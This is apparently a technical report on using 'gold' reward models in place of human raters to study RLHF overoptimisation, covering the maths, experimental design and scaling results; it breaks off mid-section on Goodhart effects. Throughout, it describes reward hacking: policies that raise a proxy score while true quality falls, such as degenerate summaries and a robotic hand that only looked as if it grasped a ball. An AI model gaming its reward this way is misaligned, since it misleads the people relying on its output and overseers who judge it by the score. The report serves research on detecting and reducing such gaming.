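# Gold reward models as stand-ins for human raters in RLHF research: what simulated preference labels can and cannot show

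## Why researchers replace human raters with a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then use that model's scores to train the first one further. They adopted this method because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

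Much of the research on how RLHF goes wrong involves no new human ratings. Researchers instead treat the scores of one large reward model, called the "gold" model, as the truth. The gold model labels the training data in place of people and also grades the result. Researchers accept this substitute because of how the training works and what it costs to check the outcome with real raters.

### The RLHF pipeline

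*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of the pipeline, which produced InstructGPT. It starts from a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text and may continue a question instead of answering it. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, and its action is to write a response.

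The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. The comparison dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

The comparisons train the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a fine-tuned language model by removing the final layer, which predicts words, so that the network would output a score instead. To get from pairwise choices to scores they needed an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. For a prompt x and two responses a and b, with r for the reward,

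P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response) )

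over all the comparisons. If the reward model puts the preferred response two points ahead, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it puts the rejected one two points ahead, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly larger. Only differences enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and researchers have to fix the zero point by convention. In InstructGPT it was the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations.

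The last step uses the reward model to improve the policy. One of the two common methods, best-of-n sampling, doesn't change the policy's weights. It draws n responses from the initial policy, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is simple but wasteful, since it generates n responses for every one it keeps.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the weights themselves. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the weights a little so that high-scoring responses become more likely, with a restraint on how much any one update can change. Left at that, the policy could drift into text unlike anything the reward model met in training. Researchers therefore usually subtract a penalty. In the version that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*,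 used to train models to summarise Reddit posts, the quantity to be maximised is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

where π is the policy under training, π₀ is the initial policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become much more probable than it was at the start loses some of its reward. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the term: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it holds the responses near the kind on which the reward model was trained.

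The PPO stage of InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. People can later compare responses from the new policy, but during optimisation only the reward model's scores determine which responses count as better.

### Distance from the initial policy

The penalty contains a quantity that recurs throughout this field. Averaged over the responses that the policy under training produces, the logarithm in it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the new policy and the old one:

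KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

Researchers use the KL divergence between the new policy and the initial policy as a rough gauge of how much optimisation has taken place. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. At one nat, the new policy gives its own responses, on average (using the geometric mean), about 2.7 times the probability that the initial policy gave them.

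For PPO they have to estimate it from samples. For best-of-n there is a formula, which Stiennon and colleagues state in an appendix:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each possible response has a percentile u, between 0 and 1, in the reward model's ranking. For a single draw from the initial policy, this percentile is uniformly distributed. The best of n draws has a percentile at or below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the density of its percentile is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from the initial policy is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, whichever reward model ranks the responses.

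The result is 1.4 nats for n = 10, about 5.9 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000. It grows logarithmically, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples adds only about four nats.

Many papers treat the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula already gives 1.4 nats at n = 10 and rises without limit as n grows. It fails here because the derivation above assumes that percentiles are continuous, so that no two draws coincide. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the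 most likely response, so at n = 1,000 that response has to be much rarer than one in two million for the bound to guarantee a small error. Long free-form answers can easily be that rare, but one-word answers will not be.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

A reward model approximates the preferences of the people whose choices it was trained on. It has limited capacity, and it was trained on a modest number of comparisons over a fairly narrow range of responses. A response can score highly because people would like it or because the reward model overrates it, and optimising harder for the score finds more of both kinds.

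The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the measure is the score from the proxy reward model, which is the model the policy is optimised against. Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while the score treated as true levels off or falls.

Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, a distinction Lambert draws in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones under the same metric, so a held-out test set exposes the problem. An overoptimised policy improves its proxy score on new prompts as well as old ones. Because the fault is in the proxy itself, researchers need a different measure to detect it.

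Stiennon and colleagues optimised a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, some lightly and some very heavily, and asked human labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse even as the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with the labellers' preferences. After the heaviest optimisation, the summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics kept little beyond the rough gist. It read "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a burst of question marks and profanity.

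It is obvious without a careful experiment that something has gone wrong there. It is much harder to tell where the decline began, how steep it was, and whether a larger reward model or more comparisons would have postponed it, because answering those questions takes many measurements along the curve.

### What it costs to ask people

A study of overoptimisation needs human labels twice, first to train the proxy and then to measure how good the optimised policy is. The training set for the summarisation work alone took thousands of labeller hours. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use a gold model because of this expense, which they say had kept researchers from carefully measuring an effect they had often seen.

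An illustrative calculation gives the scale. Suppose a researcher wants to plot the policy's win rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which people prefer its response to one from a fixed baseline, at increasing distances from the initial policy. For a win rate p estimated from m independent labels, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / m ).

Near 50%, an interval of plus or minus 2 percentage points requires m = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², which is about 2,400 labels. That buys one point on one curve. To see how the curve changes with the size of the reward model, the researcher might train nine sizes and measure each at 15 distances:

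| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Labels for one point | 2,400 |
| Points (9 sizes × 15 distances) | 135 |
| Labels in all | 324,000 |
| Price per 1,000 labels | $300 |
| Cost of one set of curves | about $97,000 |

The price is the one *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports for crowdworkers. They were paid a median of $21 an hour. At that rate, the bill would cover about 4,600 hours of work, or about seven weeks for a full-time team of sixteen.

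The nine sizes and 15 distances are assumptions, and a real study could need more or fewer labels than the total. A researcher who fits a smooth curve through all the points can tolerate more noise in each. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the labels needed to train the proxies, and it sets a lenient standard of precision. Overoptimisation is measured as the difference between the peak and a later point, and that difference is more uncertain than either point alone. Estimating it to within 2 percentage points takes about 4,800 labels at each of the two points. In general, halving the interval quadruples the number of labels needed.

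A large laboratory could pay $97,000 for one set of curves, but researchers would need another set for each change they wanted to test, such as halving the training data, using a bigger policy, strengthening the KL penalty or changing the random seed. Ten variations would cost close to a million dollars, and a mistake in the set-up would mean paying for some of them again.

A gold reward model eliminates nearly all of this expense. Scoring a response takes one pass through a network, so researchers can score every response at every distance, for as many proxies as their computing power allows. The gold model also gives a response the same score each time, which a panel of raters will not reliably do, and another team with a copy of the model can repeat the measurement exactly. However, the scores measure agreement with a model rather than with human raters.

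## How a gold-model experiment is built

Researchers pick one reward model, called the gold model, and treat its score for a response as the response's true quality throughout the experiment. How well the gold model predicts human choices is a separate question. Even if it predicted them badly, the experiment would still run as designed, because its results describe how a proxy relates to the gold model.

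Gao and colleagues give an example in which the gold score doesn't match what people would prefer. They list the answers that best-of-n sampling picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" One was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Another, picked from a much larger number of samples, described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, and it scored 0.55. Most people would surely choose the sponge. The experiment treats the pothole as the better answer because its gold score is higher, and since the proxy also scored it higher, the proxy counts as having ranked the pair correctly.

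Overoptimisation can occur because the proxy departs from the labels or because the labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand trained on human feedback, which learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. The raters' labels were misleading, so even a proxy that reproduced them perfectly would have rewarded the wrong behaviour. A gold-model experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from the labels, and Gao and colleagues name this as their paper's main limitation.

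### The models and the comparisons

Gao and colleagues based their experiment on InstructGPT and used the same broad mix of written instructions as prompts. Each initial policy was a pretrained GPT-3 model that they fine-tuned on the contractors' demonstrations. In most runs, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They kept it at that size while they varied the reward model, so that differences in the results could not come from changes in policy size.

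"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues trained on rankings by human contractors as its gold model. Human preferences enter the experiment only through this model, which stays fixed throughout.

The proxies had the same architecture as the gold model and ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers also trained two smaller proxies but left them out because they did little better than chance at predicting the labels. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) give the usual reason for this gap, which is that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited capacity to capture, and a proxy much smaller than its gold model has a similar limitation.

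To make the training data, the researchers sampled two responses to each prompt from the initial policy, scored both with the gold model, and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, keeping 90,000 for training and holding out the rest to measure how well each proxy predicted which response the gold model scored higher. This check shows whether a proxy has learned its task on ordinary responses, but not how it will score the unusual responses that heavy optimisation later produces, because the data contains none of those.

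They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in some experiments and PPO in others. They set the KL penalty to zero except in the runs that tested the penalty. They recorded the average proxy and gold scores of the responses at a series of distances from the initial policy, but did not use the gold scores in the optimisation.

Because the same model labels the training data and judges the outcome, the gap between the proxy and gold scores is easy to interpret. A proxy that reproduced the gold model exactly would show no gap at any distance, so any gap must come from the proxy. It may have been too small, had too few comparisons to learn from, been trained imperfectly, or scored responses unlike those in its training set. With human raters, a gap could also arise because one group labelled the data and another judged the outcome, or because the same people changed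 their minds.

### Why the higher score always wins

Human raters sometimes pick the worse response. A researcher can imitate this by sampling each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the pair. Gao and colleagues initially tried this but switched to deterministic labels, in which the response with the higher score is always marked as preferred, because sampling gave noisier results.

Sampling adds the most noise when the two scores are close, because the label is then nearly random. Such pairs can be common. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, sampled labels for 300,000 comparisons from the scores of a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the deterministic ones. A proxy needs more comparisons to average out this many errors, and with a fixed number of comparisons the curves scatter more.

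The two labelling rules are the ends of one range. If the researcher multiplies every gold score by a factor k before sampling, the better response gets the label with probability σ(k × difference). For two responses half a point apart, this is 62% at k = 1 and 99.3% at k = 10, and the labels become deterministic as k grows. The noise in sampled labels therefore depends on the scale of the gold scores. Two researchers who both sample from the Bradley-Terry model can get very different error rates if one gold model spreads its scores more widely than the other. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which labels simulated behaviour with a known reward function, uses the limit of large k to compare noisy labels with noiseless ones.

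Deterministic labels also discard the size of the gap between the two gold scores. A pair whose scores differ by 0.1 produces the same kind of training example as a pair whose scores differ by 3, even though the first is nearly a tie. This affects the scale of the proxy's scores, so researchers have to correct for it before they can compare proxy and gold on one graph.

### Putting the scores on one scale

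The raw scores of two reward models are not comparable, because each model's zero point is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues therefore recentred every reward model by subtracting its average score for the initial policy, so that positive scores are gains over that average and negative scores are losses. They also rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, which makes one unit equal to one standard deviation.

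The proxies also needed a correction called recalibration. With deterministic labels, a proxy that already ranks a pair correctly can reduce its loss on that pair by moving the scores further apart. Its score differences therefore tend to imply more confidence than the gold model's scores support. Sampled labels would stop this, because close pairs would sometimes carry the opposite label, and a proxy that had moved their scores far apart would then incur a large loss.

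To correct this, the researchers went back to a validation set and gave each pair a soft label, p, which is the probability that the gold model's scores imply. They then multiplied the proxy's scores by one factor, c, chosen to minimise the average of

−[ p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q) ], where q = σ( c × difference in proxy score ).

If the gold scores for a pair differ by 0.4, p is 0.60. If the proxy scores the same response 2 points higher, it implies a probability of 0.88. Multiplying the proxy's difference by 0.2 would reduce it to 0.4 and make the two probabilities equal. The same factor has to be used for every pair, so its actual value is a compromise between them.

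Gao and colleagues made all these adjustments after the experiments had finished. Subtracting a constant and multiplying by a positive factor don't change the order of the responses, so best-of-n sampling would have picked the same ones either way. The researchers thought an effect on PPO was unlikely because Adam, the algorithm that turns the training signal into changes in the weights, is insensitive to the overall scale of that signal, but they could not rule out a slight effect.

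### Estimating the best-of-n curve

Plotting a best-of-n curve requires the expected gold score at many values of n. One way to estimate it is to repeat the selection many times for each n and average the winners' gold scores. Each repetition takes n responses, and those responses are not reused for other values of n. Gao and colleagues used an estimator that needs fewer responses, from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a question-answering system with access to a web browser.

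The researcher draws one pool of N responses to a prompt, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest. In principle, the estimate for a given n is the average over every possible subset of n responses from the pool, taking from each subset the gold score of the response that the proxy ranks highest. Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy score from lowest to highest, and let G(i) be the gold score of the response in position i. That response wins a subset when the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 positions below. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, this happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, so

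expected gold score at n = sum, over i from n to N, of [ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) ] × G(i).

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated pools equals the true value. Each subset is a fair sample of n independent responses, so the gold score of its winner has the correct expected value, and so does the average of these scores.

A pool of four is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that the responses, sorted by proxy score, have gold scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and let the proxy scores be simply 1, 2, 3 and 4. For n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The response in the lowest position wins none of them, the next wins one, the next wins two, and the top one wins three. The expected gold score is therefore

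(1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.4) / 6 = 3.5 / 6 = 0.58.

The other values follow in the same way:

| n | Number of subsets | Subsets won by each response, lowest proxy score first | Expected gold score | Expected proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.58 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 0.53 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 4.00 |

This is a small overoptimisation curve. The proxy score rises at every step, while the gold score peaks at n = 2 and ends below its starting value. The proxy ranks the first three responses correctly, and its only error is putting a mediocre response at the top. That response makes up a quarter of the average at n = 1 and all of it at n = 4.

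Four responses were enough to estimate all four values here, whereas separate draws would have taken ten responses for one estimate at each n. The saving is much larger in practice, but the estimate becomes less reliable as n approaches N. When n equals N, it depends on a single response for each prompt, so researchers average over many prompts. Aouad and colleagues used 128 prompts with 8,192 responses to each.

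The estimator still requires a pool of scored responses. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with both the proxy and the gold model, which took about 700 hours of computing on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. PPO has no comparable shortcut, because every update changes the policy, and measuring a later version requires new responses from that version.

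### Designs that look similar

Researchers used synthetic labellers well before anyone built a gold reward model for language. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli tested a method of learning from comparisons, using their own statistical model of a rater to generate the feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to larger problems: eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. In parallel runs, a program replaced the contractors and immediately chose whichever clip had earned more reward in the underlying task, or reported a tie if the two had earned the same. The researchers also used the task's reward to grade the trained agents.

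A gold-model experiment has the same structure, with one function used both to generate the labels and to evaluate the result. But the score in an Atari game defines success at the game, while a gold reward model is an estimate of human preferences learned from a sample of human choices, and that estimate can be poor.

A written reward function may still differ from a rater's judgment. The standard robotics tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person judging from video cannot see torque.

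Researchers still use reward functions in this way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, study pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses for people with diabetes, and motorway driving. For each task, a known reward function labels pairs of possible outcomes, either deterministically or by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers learn a new reward function from these labels and check how closely its ranking of 500 simulated runs matches the known function's ranking. In separate experiments, a language model labels the pairs after reading a statement of the task's goals. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) also samples labels from a task's hidden reward, but only to build controlled datasets. All these tasks have rewards that somebody can write down.

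Language models can also replace human raters in training an actual product. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training an assistant on a language model's judgements of which response better follows a set of written principles. The developers want a good assistant, and they use the model's judgements because they are cheaper or more consistent than people's. They do not define those judgements as the truth, and they can discover by other means, such as asking users, that the feedback was poor. In a gold-model experiment, researchers need the policy only for their measurements.

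A gold model supplies judgements for both training and evaluation in the same experiment. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) lists work on these two uses separately. A prompted judge is often used only for evaluation, as when researchers ask a large chatbot which of two finished policies gave the better answer. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses both designs. A gold model labels and grades in its simulations, and GPT-4 compares the responses in its experiments without a gold model. If a proxy is trained on people's choices and GPT-4 then rates the result poorly, the proxy may have misjudged what people prefer, or GPT-4's judgements may differ from those of the people who labelled the data. The second explanation is ruled out when one gold model supplies both the labels and the evaluation.

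A gold model is most easily confused with a second reward model trained on human labels. Nakano and colleagues divided their human comparisons and trained two reward models on separate parts. They used one to select the best of n answers and the other, the validation reward model, to predict how people would rate the selected answers. As in a gold-model experiment, the model that scored the answers played no part in selecting them. But both models learned from people, and neither learned from the other. The researchers could also compare the validation model's predictions with human judgements, and the predictions matched well for n up to 64. For large enough n, they expected the predictions to be too high, because the validation model would eventually be overoptimised as well. A gold model's scores cannot be too high in this sense, because they are the standard within its experiment.

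### Later versions with public models

The gold model in the original experiment was not public, so other groups had to rebuild the design with substitutes. Coste and colleagues used prompts from AlpacaFarm and built the policy and proxies from Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes. Their gold model was AlpacaFarm's reward model, which was trained on human preferences and is about as large as the original gold model. Because human annotators often disagree, they made a second set of labels with 25% deliberately reversed, alongside the clean set. Miao and colleagues kept most of this design but trained their own gold model, starting from the chatbot Vicuna-7B and using 20,000 AlpacaFarm comparisons. They then reused the instructions from those comparisons to generate the pairs for the proxy.

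Two studies from 2026 use much larger gold models. Aouad and colleagues stay close to the original design, keeping its best-of-n estimator and measuring gains from the initial policy's average. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses reward models that write a verdict, A or B, instead of giving a score.

| Study | Gold model | Proxy sizes | Family of proxies and policy | Label rule |
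|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | InstructGPT reward model, 6B | 3M to 3B | GPT-3 | Higher gold score wins |
| Coste and colleagues | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7B | 7M, 44M, 1.3B | Pythia | Higher gold score wins; second version with 25% reversed |
| Miao and colleagues | Reward model built on Vicuna-7B | 70M, 410M, 1.4B | Pythia | Higher gold score wins; second version with 25% reversed |
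| Aouad and colleagues | Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | Qwen3 | Higher gold score wins; second version sampled from Bradley-Terry |
| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | Qwen3 | Gold model's verdict, A or B |

(M stands for million parameters and B for billion.)

The Pythia proxies in the first two rebuilt versions overlap more than their reported sizes suggest. Coste and colleagues started from models with 14M, 70M and 1.4B parameters, but the sizes they report exclude the word-prediction layer they removed, which makes up a large share of a small model. Pythia is still used in gold-model experiments. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) test a new training method against a gold model, using policies from Pythia and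 Qwen2.5, an older relative of Qwen3.

The size gap between the gold model and the proxy is meant to imitate the complexity of human preferences, and it varies widely between experiments. The largest proxy has half as many parameters as the gold model in the original experiment, roughly a fifth as many in Coste and colleagues' experiment, and about a seventeenth as many in Aouad and colleagues' experiment.

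The studies also differ in whose writing the gold model labels. In most, it labels pairs of responses from a language model, usually the initial policy, so the proxy learns from the kind of text it will score when optimisation begins. Raychev and colleagues instead had their gold model label pairs of stories by human authors, and the proxies were not given the policy's own stories until optimisation.

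## Measuring overoptimisation: the gold-score curves

As Gao and colleagues optimised a policy against a proxy, its gold score followed a simple curve whose form depended on the method of optimisation. They wrote both forms in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling they found

R = d(a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning with PPO

R = d(a − b·log d).

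R is the policy's average gold score minus the initial policy's average, so it starts at zero. The researchers estimated the coefficients a and b from the data. (They use the names α and β, but this report already uses β for the strength of the KL penalty.) When both coefficients are positive, each curve rises to a peak and then falls. A larger b makes the peak lower and brings it closer to the start.

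Plotting the gold score against d instead of the KL divergence itself makes overoptimisation easier to see. Suppose that the gold scores of the initial policy's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Shifting the whole distribution up by δ takes a KL divergence of δ²/2, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence, and the gain equals √2·d. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than this at a given divergence if the scores are normal. Perfect optimisation therefore gives a straight line when plotted against d, and overoptimisation appears as a curve bending away from it.

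The reinforcement learning form can't be right near the origin, because its slope there is infinite, which would mean an unlimited gain per unit of distance from the initial policy. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve lies above the √2·d limit whenever d is below about 0.19, or a KL divergence of 0.04 nats. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which made the slope finite, but the fitted curve then extrapolated much worse. They also tried d(a − b·d^γ), which has an extra coefficient to fit and is the same as the best-of-n form when γ = 1. The best values of γ were small, and for small γ, d^γ is close to 1 + γ·log d, so the result is nearly the logarithmic form.

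### Where the curves peak

The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = a·d − b·d² has the slope a − 2b·d, which gives

d* = a/2b and R* = a²/4b.

The gold score returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the distance is twice what it was at the peak and the KL divergence is four times as large.

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b·log d. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so

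d* = exp(a/b − 1) and R* = b·d*.

The score here returns to its starting value at e times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

With the invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, with a gain of one standard deviation in gold score. Reaching that peak takes about 147 samples, found by solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4. The gain would be gone at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples. In the reinforcement learning formula, the same coefficients put the peak at d = e³ ≈ 20, a KL divergence of about 403 nats, with a gain of 5.0 standard deviations. The coefficients are therefore comparable only between curves for the same method.

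The two peaks also differ in how much they depend on b:

| With a = 1 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: KL divergence at the peak | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Best-of-n: gain at the peak | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Reinforcement learning: KL divergence at the peak | 403 | 106 |
| Reinforcement learning: gain at the peak | 5.0 | 3.1 |

Increasing b by a fifth moves the reinforcement learning peak about three-quarters of the way to the origin, because the peak's position depends exponentially on a/b. Predicting when to stop training therefore requires precise coefficients, and small fitting errors matter much more than they would for best-of-n.

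Gao and colleagues plot the maximum best-of-n gold score that their form predicts for each proxy. The graph's caption gives the formula as α/2β, or a/2b in the notation used here, which is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The maximum itself is a²/4b. The two are equal only if a = 2, and in the example above the distance is 2 and the maximum is 1. It is unclear from the caption alone which quantity the researchers plotted, so anyone reusing the formula should work from the derivation.

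### How well the forms predict

A curve with two free coefficients can fit many humps after the fact, so predicting new data is a harder test of the best-of-n form. Gao and colleagues settled on the form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the form predicted the new gold scores well. The extrapolation was shorter than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because the curve is a function of d, which grew only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

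The evidence for the reinforcement learning form is weaker. The researchers chose this form after trying several on their data, then fitted it to the early part of each curve and compared it with the later part. That check shows that the coefficients are stable along a curve, but it doesn't test the choice of form on data they hadn't seen.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. For best-of-n, these scores look linear in d, but they bend slightly and a linear fit worked badly. Fitting the same two forms as for the gold scores gave much smaller values of b and underestimated the proxy scores at high KL divergence. The lack of a formula limits the practical use of the curves, because outside a simulation the proxy score is the only one a developer can read at every step. A developer who could predict both scores would know how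 large a gap to expect between them.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

The main experiment varied the size of the proxy and kept the policy size and the amount of training data fixed. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fitted every size, and only b changed. In both cases b became smaller as the proxy grew, so larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. Because the trend is smooth, researchers can use the coefficients of proxies they have trained to estimate the peak for one they have not.

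The amount of training data had a less regular effect. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but the coefficients followed no clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance, which gives a loss of 0.693. These proxies had too few distinct examples, and more training steps on the same ones did little to help. Averaged over sizes, proxies trained once on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs. Four passes through the same comparisons only reduced it to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

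Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up. Aouad and colleagues, using newer models, fitted one smooth curve that begins at 600 comparisons, which also suggests that 2,000 comparisons is not a general minimum.

That curve gives the law for data size that the original experiment lacked. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, let n vary up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. The peak gain grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since multiplying the data by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3%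 for growth in line with √M and 57.1% for growth in line with M.

The data are stronger evidence against those faster kinds of growth than for √(log M). Plain log M explained 99.0% for the same proxy, which is practically as good, and it fit very slightly better with noisy labels. √(log M) fit better for the two larger proxies. The researchers also have a theoretical reason to prefer √(log M). In their model, a policy's gain can't exceed a limit set by the smaller of the KL divergence and roughly log M, so moving further from the initial policy helps only if there are enough comparisons to guide the choice of response. They did not refit the two forms in d.

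Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimised against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger policy might be expected to peak sooner because it would be better at finding the proxy's mistakes. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly identical. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. As the researchers note, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

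"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that a proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons might determine its robustness, whether that accuracy comes from model size or data, but reports only weak evidence for this.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did for the same gain in gold score, and it overoptimised at a higher KL divergence. Best-of-n only picks among responses sampled from the initial policy, whereas each PPO update builds on the previous one. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

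The KL divergence counts every change in the policy, even those unrelated to quality. If a policy learned to prefer one of two equally good synonyms, the divergence would rise but neither score would change. A well-aimed change that adds little divergence could also alter the responses a great deal. A statement such as "the gold score peaks at 10 nats" therefore means little unless it specifies the optimisation method.

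When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. At first, PPO needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

The experiments with a KL penalty used a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Developers add the penalty hoping for better responses at any given distance from the initial policy, but here the gold score at a given distance was the same whatever the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the training early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the settings of the training algorithm. PPO's built-in restraint on the size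 of each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

To explain the shape of the curves, Gao and colleagues use four kinds of Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, arises when the proxy score is the true score X plus independent noise Z. The highest-scoring responses are then partly good and partly lucky. If both averages are zero and both variables are normal,

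expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) ).

The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts X from X + Z, which is the covariance of X and X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. Since the noise is independent of X, the covariance is Var(X). For normal variables, this line gives the exact expected value of X given X + Z. Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version for noise that is not normal but stays within narrow bounds.

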